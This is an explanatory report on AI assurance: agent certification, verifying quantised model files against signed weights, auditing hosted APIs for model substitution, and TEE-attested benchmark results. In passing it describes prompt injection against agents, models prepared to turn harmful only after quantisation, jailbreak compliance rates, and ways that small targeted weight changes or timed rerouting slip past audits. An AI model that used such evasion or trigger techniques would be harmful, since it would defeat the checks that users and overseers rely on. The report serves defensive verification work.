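In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, announced a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

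AIUC-1 addresses risks outside the scope of SOC 2, such as an agent that takes actions nobody authorised or obeys instructions hidden in a document. It has more than 50 controls and includes technical tests of the agent, which AIUC repeats every quarter between annual audits. The certificate is therefore much more closely tied to the composite that a customer uses than an examination of the company's routines would be.

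The scope is still narrow. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, written before the joint offering, that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools, data and settings. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG's certificate, for example, covered one internal agent that interviews staff about their expertise. A KPMG representative said that the certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". Zeltser also sees a conflict of interest, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That is a real incentive, but its strength depends on the size of the insurance, and it applies only to losses the policy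 covers, which may not include harm to everyone the agent affects.

Even a strict AIUC-1 audit would have given little protection against the attack on LiteLLM. Suppose an agent passed its tests in February and its software installed the latest version of LiteLLM at every restart. If it restarted at noon on 24 March, it would have loaded the malware while its certificate was still valid. A quarterly test would have been very unlikely to fall within those two and a half hours. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. They should also ask which software packages it covered, and whether the vendor can change any of these without a new test.

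## Quantised models: the signed weights and the file that runs

People who run a language model on their own computer usually run a quantised copy, whose lower-precision weights fit on the machine, rather than the files its developer released. If the developer signed the original weights, the signature is still valid, but it covers files that these users have never loaded. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that people usually check only whether such a copy is still capable, and assume that it refuses the same requests.

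### How quantisation works and who does it

Developers commonly release each weight as a 16-bit number. A 4-bit copy has only sixteen possible codes for a weight, so the quantisation program divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. To run the model, the computer multiplies each code by its block's scale, which gives roughly the original weight. In a block with a scale of 0.02, for instance, a weight of 0.113 gets the code 6 and comes back as 0.12. The program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest total error. It can also count errors in influential weights more heavily by using an importance matrix, a set of statistics that somebody collected by running the model on sample text.

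Many quantised copies are in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. The converter, the person or organisation that makes the copy, is usually not the model's developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced five years of downloads from Hugging Face and found new intermediaries that repackage other people's models. Three such groups accounted for more than 22 per cent of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. Among the most popular models, the quantised share of downloads rose from 3.8 per cent in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025. IBM is one developer that makes its own copies, using an automated process called *gguf* to convert, test and publish GGUF versions of its Granite models.

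Several intermediaries often convert the same model. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that 61 of the 100 most popular models were available from at least two publishers. They then grouped files from different publishers by model and quantisation setting. In 724 of the 738 groups, the publishers had no identical file in common, often because they made different choices, such as which sample text to use. Because honest copies nearly always differ, a user can't check one publisher's copy by comparing its hash with another's.

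### What each signature covers

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the conversion as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantised file and T is the conversion. The inputs are:

- W, the full-precision weights
- θ, the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model
- C, the calibration data, meaning the importance matrix if the converter used one
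- M, the other parts, such as the tokenizer and the chat template, which puts a user's message into the layout that the model expects
- E, the environment, which includes the version of the quantisation program, the type of processor, and the compiler that turned the program's source code into a working program

A signature on W lets a user verify W and nothing else. Q has different bytes and therefore a different hash, so the user has no signed hash to compare it with. The user can't work out the right hash from W alone, because it also depends on the other four inputs. A publisher could offer a correctly made copy, a badly made copy and a copy with altered weights, all under the signed model's name, and the developer's signature on W would be valid in each case.

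The converter could sign Q instead. This would prove where Q came from, but not that Q is a faithful conversion of W, because a converter that had altered the weights could also sign the result. The next major version of OMS may allow a signed statement that Q is a quantised copy of W, but this would still be the converter's own claim. To check it, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results, which Liu and Tsai call re-derivation.

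Repeating a conversion is far easier than repeating a training run. Liu and Tsai converted models of up to 14 billion parameters on one Apple computer and one workstation.

### Could an outsider repeat the conversion?

To find out how often publishers disclose enough for this, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. The researchers chose one file from each, read its header (the part that describes the contents) and searched the model cards to check whether an outsider would have the full-precision weights, the version of the quantisation program, the importance matrix if there was one, and a record of the build environment. The Independent Verifiability Rate, which they define as the share of files that a third party can re-derive exactly, was 0 out of 198 under this protocol.

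The weights and calibration data were available for 148 of the 198. Every repository lacked a record of the build environment. Nineteen model cards listed the version of llama.cpp, but none listed the compiler or the type of processor that the converter had used.

Liu and Tsai stress that this measures what publishers disclose and does not show that the files are impossible to reproduce. The test's design also partly determined the result, because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. An outsider can also try several likely environments to see whether one produces the same file. This would work for at least three of the 198, but nobody knows how many more, because the researchers tried it on only a few.

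The figure of 148 is probably too high, because the study counted the original model's public weights as the source even when someone had trained that model further before converting it. Only 111 repositories contained a full-precision file of their own.

### Rebuilding one file

The attempts to rebuild particular files are more informative than the zero. One of these files was a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Its publisher, bartowski, discloses more than most, including the full-precision file, the importance matrix and the version of llama.cpp. The weights are in 335 tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. Liu and Tsai compared their conversion with the published file tensor by tensor. They used an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and an ARM processor, the type in recent Apple computers.

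| Processor and compiler setting | Matching tensors, using the model card's information | Matching tensors, after adding the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| x86, default (contraction off) | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| ARM, default (contraction on) | 140 of 335 | 193 of 335 |
| ARM, contraction off | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |

The model card gives the recipe only as "Q4_K_M", a standard preset, but bartowski kept 75 tensors at a higher precision than the preset specifies. On the x86 machine, the preset therefore reproduced 260 of the 335 tensors, and the actual recipe reproduced all of them. Bartowski offers this model in 23 quantised versions. None of them matched when Liu and Tsai used only the information on the card, and all 23 matched once they added the recipe. Adding the recipe also raised the match for a model from IBM's Granite family, converted by bartowski too, from 263 of 363 tensors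 to all 363.

The recipe consists of a few hundred short labels, which Liu and Tsai could read from the header of the published file. An outsider who reads them learns that the converter followed the recipe, but not whether the recipe was good.

The importance matrix is harder to replace. When the researchers recomputed it from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about five parts in 100,000, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A publisher has to supply the exact matrix for others to be able to check the file.

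In their best attempt, Liu and Tsai reproduced only 170 of the 339 tensors in an older file, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The version of llama.cpp used to make the file adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it, and they could not identify the publisher's environment. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the file, and the same publisher's 8-bit copy of the model matched in full. But the rebuild alone can't show whether the other 169 tensors differ because of the unknown environment or because someone altered the weights.

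### Why honest rebuilds differ

The compiler setting in the table is called floating-point contraction. Many processors can calculate a × b + c in one step and round once at the end. Without contraction, the computer rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a calculator that keeps two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 comes to 0.1 if it rounds the product first, and to 0.09 if it rounds only at the end. Real programs keep many more digits, so the differences are tiny, but when two candidate scales for a block are almost equally good, the program may choose a different one, which can change the codes of the weights in that block.

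By default, the ARM version of llama.cpp in these tests used contraction and the x86 version did not. Liu and Tsai converted another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, into four formats on both machines. The two machines produced different results for three formats and the same result for the fourth, an 8-bit format that involves no search for the best scale. With contraction off, the machines' results were identical for all four formats.

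Turning contraction off has almost no effect on how well a model predicts text. In the one model and format the researchers tested, perplexity, a measure of prediction quality for which lower is better, rose from 10.744 to 10.750. That increase of 0.06 per cent is too small to distinguish from chance. A larger effect in other models or formats would be surprising, since both settings round correctly. In July 2026 a developer proposed that llama.cpp turn contraction off by default for quantisation, and the proposal was still open in September. The change would not remove every difference. In two 8-bit files, one tensor still varied with the type of processor, although the values it represented were the same.

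Tolerating small differences between builds can let deliberate changes to the weights go undetected, even if it seems easier than eliminating the differences. Liu and Tsai compared honest differences with deliberate changes. They found that a checker who did not know the build environment could miss random changes to almost 0.2 per cent of the weights, or about two million weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Changes chosen for their effect could alter the model's answer and still pass every statistical test they tried. An exact comparison would detect these changes, but it requires honest rebuilds to match exactly.

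### A signed list of inputs

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion: the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the exact importance matrix, the other parts and the build environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion from this manifest and publish signed results, match or mismatch, in a transparency log. Users would check the log instead of repeating the conversion themselves. This would provide the missing binding between the source weights and the file that runs.

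The scheme resembles the independent rebuilding of software packages, and most of its parts already exist. The tool ggufpacker records the inputs of its conversions and publishes attestations that other machines have reproduced the results. But none of the signing and attestation standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the converter to identify the importance matrix as an input, or to describe the build environment well enough for others to recreate it. Publishers would also have to release their full-precision files, and many do not. For conversion methods that run on graphics processors and may not give identical results each time, the researchers would instead use hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

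A user also needs to know how far back the chain goes. The "source weights" in these experiments are usually the converter's own full-precision GGUF file, not the file the developer signed. Whoever converted the developer's release into that format could have altered it in the process. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one repository and got an identical file, so the chain can reach the developer's weights, but one success is weak evidence that it usually will.

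### Spot checks

A checker could save effort by re-deriving only part of a file. The converter would first commit to all the file's blocks by signing a single hash computed from the hashes of the blocks. The checker would then pick blocks at random, confirm that they belong to the signed file, and re-derive them.

Suppose that a file has N blocks and someone has altered m of them. A randomly chosen block is unaltered with probability 1 − m/N. The probability that k random blocks are all unaltered is at most (1 − m/N)ᵏ, which is no more than e^(−km/N). To detect the tampering with probability p, the checker needs this to be no greater than 1 − p, and the following number of blocks is enough:

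k = (N/m) × ln(1/(1 − p))

If 100 blocks in a file of a million are altered, N/m is 10,000. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the logarithm is ln 20, or about 3, so the checker needs to sample about 30,000 blocks, or 3 per cent of the file. If only one block is altered, the checker needs to sample 950,000 blocks for the same chance of detection.

Spot checks are therefore weakest against small, targeted changes, which statistical comparison can also miss. They also save less than they seem to, because the checker needs authentic source weights for every sampled block. If the developer signed one hash of the whole source file, the checker has to download the whole file to verify any part of it, about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Liu and Tsai prefer to re-derive the whole quantised file where possible.

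### Exact copies that still fail

Re-derivation proves that the conversion was honest, but not that the source weights were harmless. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that somebody can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but harmfully after an honest third party quantises it. The developer's signature would then be valid and every rebuild would match. Tests of the original weights could also miss the harmful behaviour, so a buyer would have to test the quantised file itself.

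Accidental faults can survive an exact rebuild too. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files of models that can write code, taken from the official library of Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally. Each file attempted 15 short programming tasks, and those that did far worse than higher-precision versions of the same model then attempted a full set of 164. Seven files solved six tasks or fewer, and six of those solved none. They ran without crashing, and one answered a request for a very simple function with a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it should do, but no working code.

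Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so the files had not been corrupted. The converter had made them without an importance matrix, which these models need at very low precision. With a matrix, the score of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, rose from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of its four failing precision levels. A smaller version of the same model worked without one, so knowing the recipe would not have been enough to tell which files were broken. The first version of the paper called the files defective conversions because Patodiya had compared them with another publisher's calibrated copies, an easy mistake to make when converters don't record their recipes.

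The failures were 2.3 per cent of the files, all of them 2-bit or 3-bit copies of small models, so most users of the library probably never encountered one. But in October 2026, two months after the tests, the five files that Patodiya rebuilt were still in the library unchanged, and its pages carried no warning. The 15 tasks take about 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Patodiya examined 66 of the files that passed further and found none that were non-functional.

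Running a file also tests the parts outside the weights. Two files from a different publisher had no chat template, so Ollama supplied a generic one, and they solved 5 and 6 of the 15 tasks. With the template the model's developers intended, the same weights solved 13 and 15.

A programming test can't show whether a copy still refuses harmful requests. Kaya compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. On 400 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it was not better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction in a different test. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, an automated judge found that the original continued into harmful content 18.0 per cent of the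 time and the copy 24.2 per cent. Human labels gave a larger but less precise estimate of the difference. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Neither Llama-3.2-3B nor Qwen2.5-3B changed significantly in the Q4_K_M format, which the worked example above uses. In an earlier audit that Kaya cites, no copy in that format changed a model's refusals by more than 3 percentage points. These results are reassuring for many users of GGUF files, but they cover only a handful of small models. Kaya found that neither the number of bits per weight nor the loss of general ability predicted which copies would change, and concluded that each copy needs its own comparison with the original.

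The developer is well placed to make that comparison because it already has the original weights and the safety tests. If it also published and signed the quantised copies it had tested, as IBM's process could allow for Granite, its signature would cover the file that people run, and they would not have to trust a separate converter. This is practical for a few popular formats, but not for the many other versions that intermediaries make. For those, a user still needs a rebuild to check the conversion and a test to check the behaviour.

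## Hosted models: the version tested and the version served

Someone who downloads a quantised model can hash and test the file, but a user of a hosted model just sends text to a provider's servers and gets text back. Only the model's name connects that service to any published test result. The name can mislead people even when every statement about it is accurate, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025.

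### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, now Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, which developers often quote when they release a model. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417. Two bullet points later, it invited readers to download Maverick, but the version they could download was not the one that had been rated.

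The rating put Maverick second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, Meta described the ranked version in small print as "optimized for conversationality". In a statement quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranked version's answers in these were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it. The Decoder notes that the differences between ratings are often marginal, so the fall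 in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality.

Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But the disclosure was easy to miss. Willison, who follows new models closely, told The Verge that he had not read the small print, and called the score "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that had earned it.

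LMArena promised to update its rules, but its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, in a superseded version from about mid-2025, did not yet require developers to confirm that the tested and released models were the same. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires written confirmation for models that people can try on Arena before their general release. If the released model turns out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. The policy doesn't link this rule to Llama 4 or explain how Arena would discover a difference.

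Even with identical weights, a model could behave differently on Arena from how it behaves elsewhere, because the April 2026 policy lets a provider choose a system prompt for the test. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, does not contain the sentence that lets providers choose one.

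If votes came in before a model's release, Arena now also marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This partly addresses the complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that companies can gain an advantage by testing many models on the site. The study found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, according to the news summary *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*. A company that publishes only its best score benefits partly from luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates this benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in. This answers the concern about luck well, but new votes correct a score only if they are for the model that people can get. LMArena's response also says that it has always published results only for publicly available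 models, which is hard to reconcile with Maverick's score of 1417.

### What an auditor has to find out

Meta at least disclosed that it had tested a different version. If a provider switches models without telling anyone, outsiders have to infer the switch from the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider that advertises one model, M_spec, but may serve another, M_alt. The substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned (further trained) version or an unrelated model. The provider may want to save money while charging the full price, or it may reroute requests when its servers are busy.

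Many customers also buy access through a relay, a company that resells many models through one interface. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that found some unofficial resellers making deceptive claims about models.

A provider may switch only some of the requests. If a share ρ goes to the substitute, the answers y to a prompt x come from a mixture:

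P_served(y|x) = (1 − ρ) × P_spec(y|x) + ρ × P_alt(y|x)

The auditor sees only the text of the answers and must decide from it whether ρ is zero. The auditor can err by accusing an honest provider (a false alarm) or by clearing one that substitutes (a miss). A test that never flags anyone raises no false alarms, so researchers first limit the false-alarm rate and then compare tests by their power, the probability of flagging a provider that substitutes.

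Suppose that a provider sends 10 per cent of requests to a substitute model, choosing each one independently. The probability that a buyer who tries ten prompts gets only the advertised model is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With 29 prompts, it falls below 5 per cent. With 200, it is practically zero, and about 20 of the answers come from the substitute, but the buyer still has to distinguish them from the other 180. The calculation also assumes that the provider chooses requests independently. A provider that reroutes requests only at busy times might serve only the advertised model during an audit at night.

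If a provider sends only some queries to a smaller model, the substitution is hard to detect from an average score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 62.8 per cent for the smaller Llama-3-8B. Sending a tenth of the questions to the smaller model would lower the larger one's score to about 76.7 per cent. A provider that doesn't disclose its settings could plausibly attribute a drop of that size to those settings.

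### From asking the model to comparing answers

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify the version being served. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, models usually gave only a family name and a developer. They answered direct questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time, and the provider's instructions could change the name they gave. Benchmarks were little better at exposing quantised copies, since the 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8 on MMLU. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half the time at telling a quantised copy from the original, which is no better than guessing.

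An auditor who has the weights could run the advertised model locally and check whether its answers match the hosted model's. Cai and colleagues tried this with two small models, setting both the hosted and local copies to always choose the most probable token. Over 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Token probabilities are much more informative than text, but many providers do not reveal them.

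Auditors compare the statistical pattern of many answers to check whether a provider is serving the model that was tested. An early test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin measures how often two collections of answers have the same token in the same position. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a quantised copy and the rest from the original model, this test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged an honest provider.

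*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets more information from each request. For every prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the provider and many from a local copy of the advertised model. The auditor scores each answer by how unusual its tokens are for that model, then ranks the provider's answer among the local ones. If the provider serves the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks spread out evenly over many prompts. If the provider serves a substitute, the ranks tend to bunch together, for instance near the unusual end.

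The auditor can use ordinary questions and send each one once, which gives a provider little chance to recognise the audit. With the same number of requests, the test had more power than Gao and colleagues' test in every situation Zhu and colleagues tried, including quantised copies and hidden instructions that weaken a model's safety behaviour. But the test assumes the auditor knows the provider's settings.

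### Why honest providers also differ

Two honest providers can serve the same weights and still produce different text. They choose the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words, and may exclude very improbable words. Some penalise repetition or add a default system prompt. They seldom document these choices. Differences in their software can also change the text. When users complained in April 2025 that the released Llama 4 models performed unevenly across services, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the services' implementations, which he said still needed to stabilise.

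An auditor who compares every provider with a single reference set-up will flag some that serve the right model. The audit in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) flagged the developer's own service for Qwen3.8-27B 26.9 per cent of the time when the calibration did not allow for repetition penalties. The false-alarm rate for that service fell to 3.5 per cent when the calibration included them.

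Allowing more set-ups makes real substitution harder to detect. Mei and colleagues adapted the rank-based test and Gao and colleagues' test to allow the same range of legitimate set-ups. With 200 requests, neither test detected any of the main cases of 10 per cent substitution. Mei and colleagues had an interest in showing that rival tests perform badly, but the result is plausible because neither test was designed for unknown settings.

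API-TAIL relies on a difference between the two kinds of change. A different temperature or penalty makes all the answers somewhat more or less typical of the model, while a substitute produces individual answers that stand out. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the provider and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. The score z is the answer's total surprisal minus the total that the model would expect, divided by the standard deviation. If the expected total is 80, the standard deviation 6 and the actual total 104, then z is 4.
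2. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores average as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still have a score above 3.
4. The auditor flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups and chose a number that honest providers would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time under any of them. The thresholds were between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

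### How well API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They collected 143,955 responses from 26 honest endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) and six substitute models. They identified honest endpoints from the providers' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked, which does not prove that all 26 served the right model. The false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent at 23 of the 26 endpoints, and the highest rate was 6.9 per cent.

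The table below gives the probability of detecting the substitute when it supplies 10 per cent of answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and were generated with the provider's default settings.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
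| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The audit almost always detects an unrelated model. It is much weaker against Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, because few of that model's answers look unusual enough to count. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit detected Qwen3.6-27B only 7 per cent of the time, even when that model produced a quarter of the answers. Doubling the number of requests did not help. The same model was fairly easy to detect when another provider hosted it, so an audit's power depends on how the substitute is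 hosted as well as on which model it is.

Mei and colleagues built each mixture from a substitute's real answers and answers they generated locally with the advertised model, so the mixtures were not real cases of cheating.

An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so a customer group or regulator could check many providers. But many of the providers it flagged could be honest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 providers substitute another model, and that the audit catches 69 per cent of them and falsely flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 35 dishonest providers and 48 honest ones. The actual false-alarm rates were mostly much lower than 5 per cent, and at those rates the audit would flag far fewer honest providers.

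Repeating the audit removes false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by unusual settings. Mei and colleagues flagged one endpoint, whose provider openly adds its own system prompt, in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. A flag is a good reason to ask a provider about its set-up, but it is weak evidence of fraud until the provider has answered.

### Models with secret weights

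Both API-TAIL and the rank-based test require a local copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use them on most leading commercial models. Miao and colleagues' audit needs only access to the developer's official service. The auditor asks the relay five simple questions, such as picking a number or a colour from a list, 50 times each. Models strongly favour particular answers to such questions. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the relay's answers with 1,000 stored answers from the official service, and a formula then combines the five results into one.

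Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for every other, for 240 combinations. For the four advertised models they tested at different budgets, the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time with 250 requests. Auditing one of these models costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. These results are for relays that replace every answer, and Miao and colleagues only simulated partial substitution.

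This audit's weakness is that it compares the relay with only one reference set-up. When Miao and colleagues kept the right model but added an instruction, such as to answer directly or in lowercase, the audit rejected DeepSeek Flash at least 99 per cent of the time. They say that they test behaviour rather than weights, and that a rejection alone cannot show whether the relay changed the model or something around it. Asking the same few questions repeatedly also makes an audit easier to recognise.

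*KBF* (2026) tests a model's identity with questions at the limits of its knowledge. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose to call when working as agents, and it rejected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models tested.

### What a passed audit supports

A passed audit is evidence that the answers to its prompts, at the time of testing, were consistent with the named model in some legitimate set-up. The strength of this evidence depends on what the audit could have detected. If a provider advertised Qwen3.8-27B but sent 5 per cent of requests to Qwen3.6-27B, an API-TAIL audit of 200 requests would miss the substitution at least 81 per cent of the time.

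A passed audit, like an exact rebuild of a quantised file, does not show that the original model is safe. It also does not show that a safety test of the named model applies to the service, because an audit that tolerates a range of set-ups may also tolerate differences that affect safety. Endpoints with 4-bit weights nearly always passed API-TAIL on short answers, although Kaya's experiments found that 4-bit copies can differ from the original in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes changes of temperature and reasoning effort from its audit, on the grounds that a relay that bills by the token makes no extra profit from them. This is sensible for catching overcharging, but a safety evaluator has to consider these settings whether or not anyone profits from changing them.

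A provider can also change the model or its settings the day after an audit. Frequent audits help but add false alarms. Daily checks with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest provider about 18 times a year, and a 1 per cent rate would reduce this to three or four. Hardware that signs a statement of which model it is running could link the audited model to the served one more directly, if the provider offers it.

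A buyer who relies on a safety test can avoid part of the problem by running the test on the endpoint its users will use, with the same settings. On the same day, the buyer could store the endpoint's answers to a fixed set of questions and compare later answers with them, using Miao and colleagues' method. A difference caused only by new settings would still be a useful warning that the safety test may be out of date. For the four models that Miao and colleagues priced, the stored answers would cost less than a dollar and each later check less than five cents.

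## Attested model cards and benchmark results

A buyer who can't run a safety test has to rely on someone else's results, usually from a model card that the model's developer wrote. A signature on the card proves only who made its claims, because a developer can sign an invented score as easily as a measured one. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues note in *LAMINATOR* (2024) that it is not always safe to trust the provider, because malicious parties can distribute models through marketplaces.

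A third party can measure the model instead. Hugging Face has a tool that lets a developer send a model to a trusted certifier, which computes a score and signs it. The certifier can vouch only for what it can compute itself, so it can't confirm which data the developer trained on, or that a particular answer came from a particular model. The developer may also want to keep its weights secret, and an auditor may want to keep its test questions secret because the developer could train the model to answer them.

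Two research proposals replace the certifier with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of what code it runs.

### How a TEE shows what it ran

A TEE can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, meaning a complete simulated computer. The owner of the server controls everything outside it, including the operating system, but software out there can't read or change what is inside. Someone elsewhere, the verifier, checks it in four steps:

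1. As the TEE starts, trusted firmware computes a hash of the code loaded into it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The TEE returns a signed report with the measurement, the challenge and any data that the code inside wants to add, such as the hash of a test result. The signature comes from an attestation key, and a chain of key certificates links that key to the processor's manufacturer.
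4. The verifier checks the key certificates and the signature, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The challenge prevents the server's owner from answering with an old report. The expected hash has to come from someone who knows what the code does. Ideally, the source is public, so anyone can build it and compute the same hash. Without an expected hash, a valid report proves only that an unknown program ran in a genuine TEE.

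Large models run on graphics cards (GPUs), and NVIDIA's recent server GPUs have their own TEE and attestation report. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier reads the GPU's driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches the reference values for those versions from NVIDIA, and compares them with the report. A language model on such hardware therefore comes with two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU.

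Benchmark results need a small change to this procedure, because someone who reads a model card months after the test did not send the challenge. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds another party, the initiator, which requests the test, sends the challenge and passes on the evidence. Later readers can still verify the signature, but they depend on the initiator or an independent record, such as a transparency log, for the date of the test.

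### Laminator: one fact at a time

Laminator, the system that Duddu and colleagues built, attests individual facts that belong on a model card. For each kind of fact, a short Python program runs inside a TEE, performs the computation and has the result signed. To attest accuracy, the program takes a model M and a test set D of N labelled examples and computes:

a = (number of examples that M labels correctly) / N

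σ = Sign("accuracy", h(M), h(D), a)

Here h is a hash function and σ is the attestation. The developer can't claim the score for another model or another test set, because either would have a different hash. The developer also doesn't have to publish the model or the data.

Other programs attest what share of the training data has some attribute, that a given training run produced a given model, and that a model gave a particular output for a particular input. The verifier has a list of approved programs, identified by their measurements, and the facts each may attest. For example, it rejects an accuracy claim from a program approved only to describe datasets. It then assembles the accepted facts into a model card.

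A reader can also combine attestations. If one shows that model M produced an answer and another shows that M scored 86 per cent on test set D, the answer came from a model with that score. A TEE cannot compute whether D is a good test, so Duddu and colleagues rely for that on certificates from organisations that the verifier trusts.

The prototype ran on Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that isolates individual programs, and used small models that classify census records, faces and film reviews. The largest had 14.7 million parameters. Attesting accuracy added at most 0.35 per cent to the running time, and attesting a training run at most 0.32 per cent. Attesting a single prediction added between 39 and 3,955 per cent. The highest figure was for the smallest model, which took less than a millisecond to make a prediction, while the attestation took about 29 milliseconds.

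Duddu and colleagues suggest a faster method for predictions, in which the TEE attests a signing key once and then signs each answer with that key. They report the added time as 0.17 to 1.17 per cent, but this appears to be a slip, because their timings, such as 0.88 milliseconds added to 0.75, give 17 to 117 per cent. The method is still a big improvement for the smallest models.

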